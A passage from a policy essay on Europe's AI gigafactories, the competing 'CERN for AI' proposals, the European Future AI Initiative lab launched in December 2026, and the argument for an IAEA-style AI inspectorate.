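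The delays suggest that governments and companies are finding this difficult. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the Spanish bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines in September, though its members include Telefónica, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS and the Catalan government. The lack of bids in October is weaker evidence, because consortia still had three weeks to submit and little reason to do so early.

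### Whose chips and whose customers?

Stan also notes that the chips will be American. EuroHPC's conversion table supports this, since every chip in it comes from Nvidia, AMD or Google. The EU responds that control of the site matters even if the hardware is foreign. A December 2025 financing agreement, summarised in Open Future's *Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) on AI Gigafactories* (2025), requires European-led consortia for this reason. EuroHPC also encourages bidders to add European chips when they expand, if the chips are good enough.

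European control helps with some risks, such as a foreign court demanding data from the operator. It helps much less if the US restricts exports of the next generation of chips. The scoring gives bidders little reason to look for alternatives to those chips. Of the 100 final points, price is worth 25, while EU added value, which includes technological sovereignty, is worth at most 6 and supply chain security less than 2.

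Another risk is that American cloud companies end up as the main users. Open Future argues that the companies with enough demand to make such large sites profitable will probably include the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Even a European-owned data centre can rent most of its chips to Amazon or Microsoft. The membership of the known consortia is less of a worry. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) names Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton as partners in one bid, and all five are European. *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (Evertiq, 2026) lists planned sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

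EuroHPC replies that big customers can support a site financially in its first years while European demand grows, and bidders must present a schedule for widening their customer base. This is a sensible way to finance a data centre, but European independence would still depend on European customers who may not appear. Open Future adds that building for them in advance steers European AI towards methods that need enormous computing centres.

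Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, doesn't share these doubts. Verdict quotes her calling access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". The 77 early proposals don't settle whether there is enough demand, because they came from organisations that wanted to build gigafactories, not from customers ready to rent them. OpenEuroLLM's shortage of computing is better evidence that Europeans would use more of it. But the project got its computing hours through a public grant, and a gigafactory needs customers who can pay.

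## The "CERN for AI" proposals and the European lab launched in December 2026

The gigafactories would give Europe more chips, but they would not create an institution where researchers from many countries work on the same problems. Scientists and politicians have long cited CERN as a model for such an institution, and several very different plans are now called "CERN for AI".

### What CERN is

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. None of them could keep up with the United States and the Soviet Union in nuclear physics on its own, and their best physicists were leaving for America. The member states pay for the laboratory and govern it under a treaty that requires it to make its results generally available. The knowledge is therefore a public good. Time on the particle accelerators is not, because each experiment leaves less time for others, and committees decide whose experiments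 get it.

Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen University, and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that has campaigned for years for a CERN for AI. In their February 2026 article *The European Commission is playing with words*, they attribute CERN's success to six features. A treaty created it. It takes only public money, and no company, single country or body like the European Commission controls it. Each member state sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing council. The treaty secures substantial long-term funding. People and machines are in one place. Researchers come from all over Europe and later take home what they have learned.

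### Three plans with the same name

Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" are vague. Wright notes in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* that it is often unclear whether the aim is to make AI safer or more capable. The more detailed plans differ in how much they would publish, which largely determines whether the result could be a commons.

Hoos and Irgens want something close to the original. Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* reports that, after ChatGPT came out, Hoos called for the EU to spend billions of euros on its own independent and transparent model. In a 2023 article, Hoos and Irgens complained that the EU had spread its AI money over many small, unconnected projects. They proposed a single centre, publicly funded and accountable to the public, whose benefits would be accessible across industry and society. That suggests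 open publication, but neither this article nor the one from 2026 gives a rule for releasing model weights.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, wants a European lab for trustworthy general-purpose AI that could one day work on the world's most advanced systems. Its *Building CERN for AI* (2025) is much more specific than anything from Hoos and Irgens, and estimates that the lab would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The lab would be a Joint Undertaking, the legal form that EuroHPC already has. CFG chose this over a treaty organisation because EuroHPC was running ten months after it was proposed, while a treaty usually takes years.

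The founding members would be EU and other European Economic Area states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay the most, vote, and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive work. A board of national representatives would set strategy, and companies could only advise. Universities and firms would do most of the research, but in-house teams at a secure site would handle projects that could also help an attacker, such as AI for cybersecurity.

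CFG's rule for releasing the lab's most advanced models has three stages:

1. At first the lab publishes its models openly, so that small companies can build on them.
2. Once a model is too dangerous to publish, for example because it could help people carry out cyberattacks or design pathogens, qualified companies get the weights under licence and help fund the lab in return.
3. If the security risk becomes extreme, the lab keeps the weights and sells access to the model on its own servers.

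The models would thus start as public goods and become less open as they improved. If the lab reached the frontier, it might have to withhold the models people most wanted. The member states would still control the lab jointly, so it could be a commons for governments, but a university in a non-member country could at best be a customer.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a worldwide version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A few companies and countries would start a civilian project, and others would join. They would first build chips and data centres secure enough that nobody could steal a model's weights, then agree on a safety plan, and only then build AI well beyond human intelligence. Brundage mainly argues that no company can easily slow down today because several are at similar levels, whereas a single project with a long lead could take its time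 over safety. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also spoke in favour of an international collaboration on advanced AI.

Under Brundage's plan, the world would receive "distilled" models, which are smaller ones trained to imitate the big one, but not the full model's weights. The project might also divide its technical secrets among its staff to limit how much a single leak could help a rival. Outsiders would know who could use the system and who could change its behaviour. The project would thus be very open about how it is run while sharing very little about its most valuable product. Brundage isn't certain that the plan is right, and thinks its biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed version that would suit the interests of companies and governments.

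### What governments did with the idea

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, the Commission wanted a "lighthouse centre" for AI research. Hoos welcomed this as a step towards a CERN for AI, but Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* reported that scientists were divided. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources", as Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* recounts, and compared it to CERN.

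In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, von der Leyen said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission then compared the gigafactories to CERN. Max Reddel of CFG called the money "very promising" but asked how anyone would run the sites. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, objected that CERN's founders had wanted to do more than pool resources, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Jones had a point, because CERN has a research programme that its members agree on, whereas a gigafactory sells computing time.

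The Commission also set up RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a virtual institute meant to give scientists better access to AI. In October 2026 it asked companies and foundations to contribute computing power, data, software licences and access to advanced models. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to make pledges (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). These contributions may well help scientists who need better models soon. But RAISE has no central laboratory, and scientists who rely on donated access could lose it if the donors stop contributing.

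In late 2025, France, Germany and the Commission announced a plan for a lab, the European Frontier AI Initiative, which was to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. It would combine public and private money, pay competitive salaries, and hand off promising projects once "private capital can take over". The Centre for Future Generations' paper *Frontier AI initiative* praised the plan and gave its launch date as the first quarter of 2026.

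### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, eight months after the end of that quarter, France and Germany launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a lab that closely resembles this plan. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined them as founders, with the Commission's support. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the lab's expected start.

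EFAI will start with more than €1 billion, according to the French president's office (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). Private founding partners, including the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, have committed €800 million over five years. The Élysée doesn't state whether the €800 million is part of the €1 billion, but it mentions the private money directly after the total, so it probably is. In that case, private partners are providing up to four-fifths of the starting money. If the €800 million is additional, the total is more than €1.8 billion.

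The founding states also plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running day and night

That is about 11 per cent of a gigafactory with 100,000 chips. According to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*, a gigafactory would have about four times as many chips as an existing AI Factory, so EFAI would need nearly half of an AI Factory's chips.

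This is a lot by the standards of European public research. It is about ten times OpenEuroLLM's big grant, and EFAI would get it every year. If the chips were H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, some 20 times what the larger Apertus 1.5 model took. EFAI would not put all of that into one model, since researchers trying new designs need many training runs, most of which fail. Unlike the Apertus team, it would have enough computing power for those failed runs.

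The computing may be worth more than the private partners' money. At €2.50 per chip-hour, one of the example prices in the gigafactory tender, 100 million hours a year would cost €250 million, or €1.25 billion over the five years. So far, the states have only planned this contribution. Unless governments buy new machines or gigafactory time, providing these hours will leave less computing time for other scientists and start-ups.

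### What the lab is for

EFAI's founders want research "beyond large language models" rather than another chatbot. This research takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing and engineering for a university. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives models of the physical world as an example. These models learn to predict what will happen in a scene, such as where a pushed cup will land, rather than the next word in a text.

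This is a sensible choice given the budget. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and EFAI's billion or so has to last five years. Even if the public computing is extra and worth €1.25 billion, EFAI has less than a tenth of what CFG thought a European lab would need for its first three years. It can't win by doing what OpenAI and Google already do with far more money. A new kind of model might need less money at first, and CFG points to the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the richest competitor doesn't always win.

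The bet could still go wrong in two ways. The new designs might not work, which is normal in research of this kind. CFG suggests that its own version of the lab would be worth the money even if only a tenth of its programmes met their goals. A design might also work so well that the next step is to train it on ten times as many chips, and EFAI would have to pass it on to someone who has them. In 2025, France, Germany and the Commission planned for such a handover. They would presumably like a European company to take over, but the companies with the most chips are American.

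EFAI's founders promise both "open science" and a new generation of European start-ups. Open science normally means publishing papers, and often data and code, but it doesn't require a lab to release its models' weights. The seven states intend to run EFAI as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets at least three EU countries set up a digital project together. EFAI also has an advisory committee, which includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS (Benchmark.pl, *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom*, 2026). At CERN, scientists sit on the council that makes the decisions.

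### Does AI need one laboratory?

CERN was needed because particle physics requires an accelerator that no single country wanted to pay for and that can only be in one place. AI has no equivalent, since a researcher in Helsinki can train a model on chips in Bologna, and cloud companies rent out similar chips by the hour.

Supporters answer that people matter more than the machine. Seifert argues in *All sounds good except when you look* that even the smartest people think and build better when they work close together, and that Europe scatters them. The EU's science advisers disagree, at least about AI for science, and have proposed an institute spread over several countries. They say in Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* that they found no consensus among scientists on the question. The article also quotes Hoos's reply that "any moonshot effort needs a visible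 focal point".

AI has no equivalent of CERN's accelerator, which is a good argument against putting all the chips on one site. It is a weaker argument against a joint lab, because experience of training large models is scarce and hard to pass on in a paper. As a compromise, CFG proposes a central site for sensitive work, with everything else spread out, partly so that more countries benefit. This would make the lab easier to agree on, but it would also encourage governments to ask for their share, a habit that Hoos and Irgens blame for the EU's failures in AI.

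### Openness, money and misuse

CERN can publish discoveries such as the Higgs boson without losing income or endangering anyone, because nobody can sell them or use them to attack a hospital's computers. A lab that builds a very capable AI model may lose income and put people in danger if it publishes the model.

CFG and Brundage propose publishing what is safe and guarding the rest, which is a reasonable answer to the risk of misuse. Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake is permanent. CFG also expects a successful European lab to attract spies. That is a reason for strong security even at a lab that plans to publish its models, since it may not know what a model can do until it has finished testing.

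CFG's rule gives the lab a financial reason to judge a model too dangerous to release openly. An open model earns nothing, a licensed one brings in money for research, and CFG thinks selling access to a hosted one could bring in more than the lab's programmes cost. Governments on the board would have to approve the safety rules, with advice from independent experts, but CFG suggests that member countries might share the surplus, so those governments could also profit from keeping models closed. Publishing the test results behind every refusal to release a model, as far as security allows, would help.

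EFAI will probably meet the commercial problem first. Its private partners are committing €800 million, and a start-up that grows out of the lab will want something its rivals don't have. The start-up could still survive open release, because companies already make money by adapting and running open software for customers. But founders and investors may well ask for a year's head start or an exclusive licence. EFAI would do well to settle its release rules before it has a valuable model, while nobody knows who would lose from them.

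### Is it still a CERN?

Hoos and Irgens object that the Commission keeps giving the name of a popular idea to something else. They wrote this ten months before EFAI's launch, about the gigafactories and the Commission's programme for AI in science, which they call largely a bundle of research grants. Their complaint about these two projects is fair, because neither is a laboratory that states run together.

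EFAI comes closer to the CERN model because it is a dedicated lab founded by several states and is meant to keep talented researchers in Europe. But it has no treaty, its first commitments cover only five years, and it relies heavily on private money, which CERN's founders ruled out to protect CERN's decisions from private interests. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the case by CESAER, an association of European universities, likewise calls for a treaty and public governance.

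Speed is the best defence of EFAI's design, because a treaty signed today might not produce a working lab for years, and by then the research questions would have changed. But a five-year commitment is a weakness if the founders are serious about research that is too long-term for venture capital. CERN's members commit for at least seven years, according to CFG. A state could promise EFAI money for longer than five years without waiting for a treaty.

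### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. In their view, the world already has enough research but lacks enforcement and the political will for it. They think a new European lab would be behind the leading companies and would do little to make them safer. Merging all the leading companies' projects and pausing everything else might help a great deal, they say, but the companies would never agree to it. They would rather have governments sign a treaty that bans the most dangerous kinds of AI, then create an agency to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

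This is a serious objection to Brundage's plan, which needs cooperation from rival companies and from governments that can barely agree on much smaller things. A treaty with inspections needs that cooperation too, but the critics reply that setting limits is easier than merging companies, and they are probably right. The nuclear precedent shows that rivals can accept inspectors, though uranium is much easier to count than computer code.

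Some proposals combine a CERN for AI with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes one in which the inspectorate would control access to chips, so that only countries with a verifiable commitment to safe practices could build up large amounts of computing power. One international facility would train the most advanced models and share them under the inspectors' supervision. Hassabis has also called for both a CERN and some equivalent of the IAEA.

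The objection matters less for EFAI, which its founders have justified mainly as a way to make Europe more competitive and independent. The seven founding states can back a lab for new kinds of AI and still negotiate a treaty, and a country with its own experienced researchers will find it easier to staff an inspectorate. But the founding states would be wrong to count the lab as their contribution to making other people's AI safe, because it gives them no power over what companies in California or China build.
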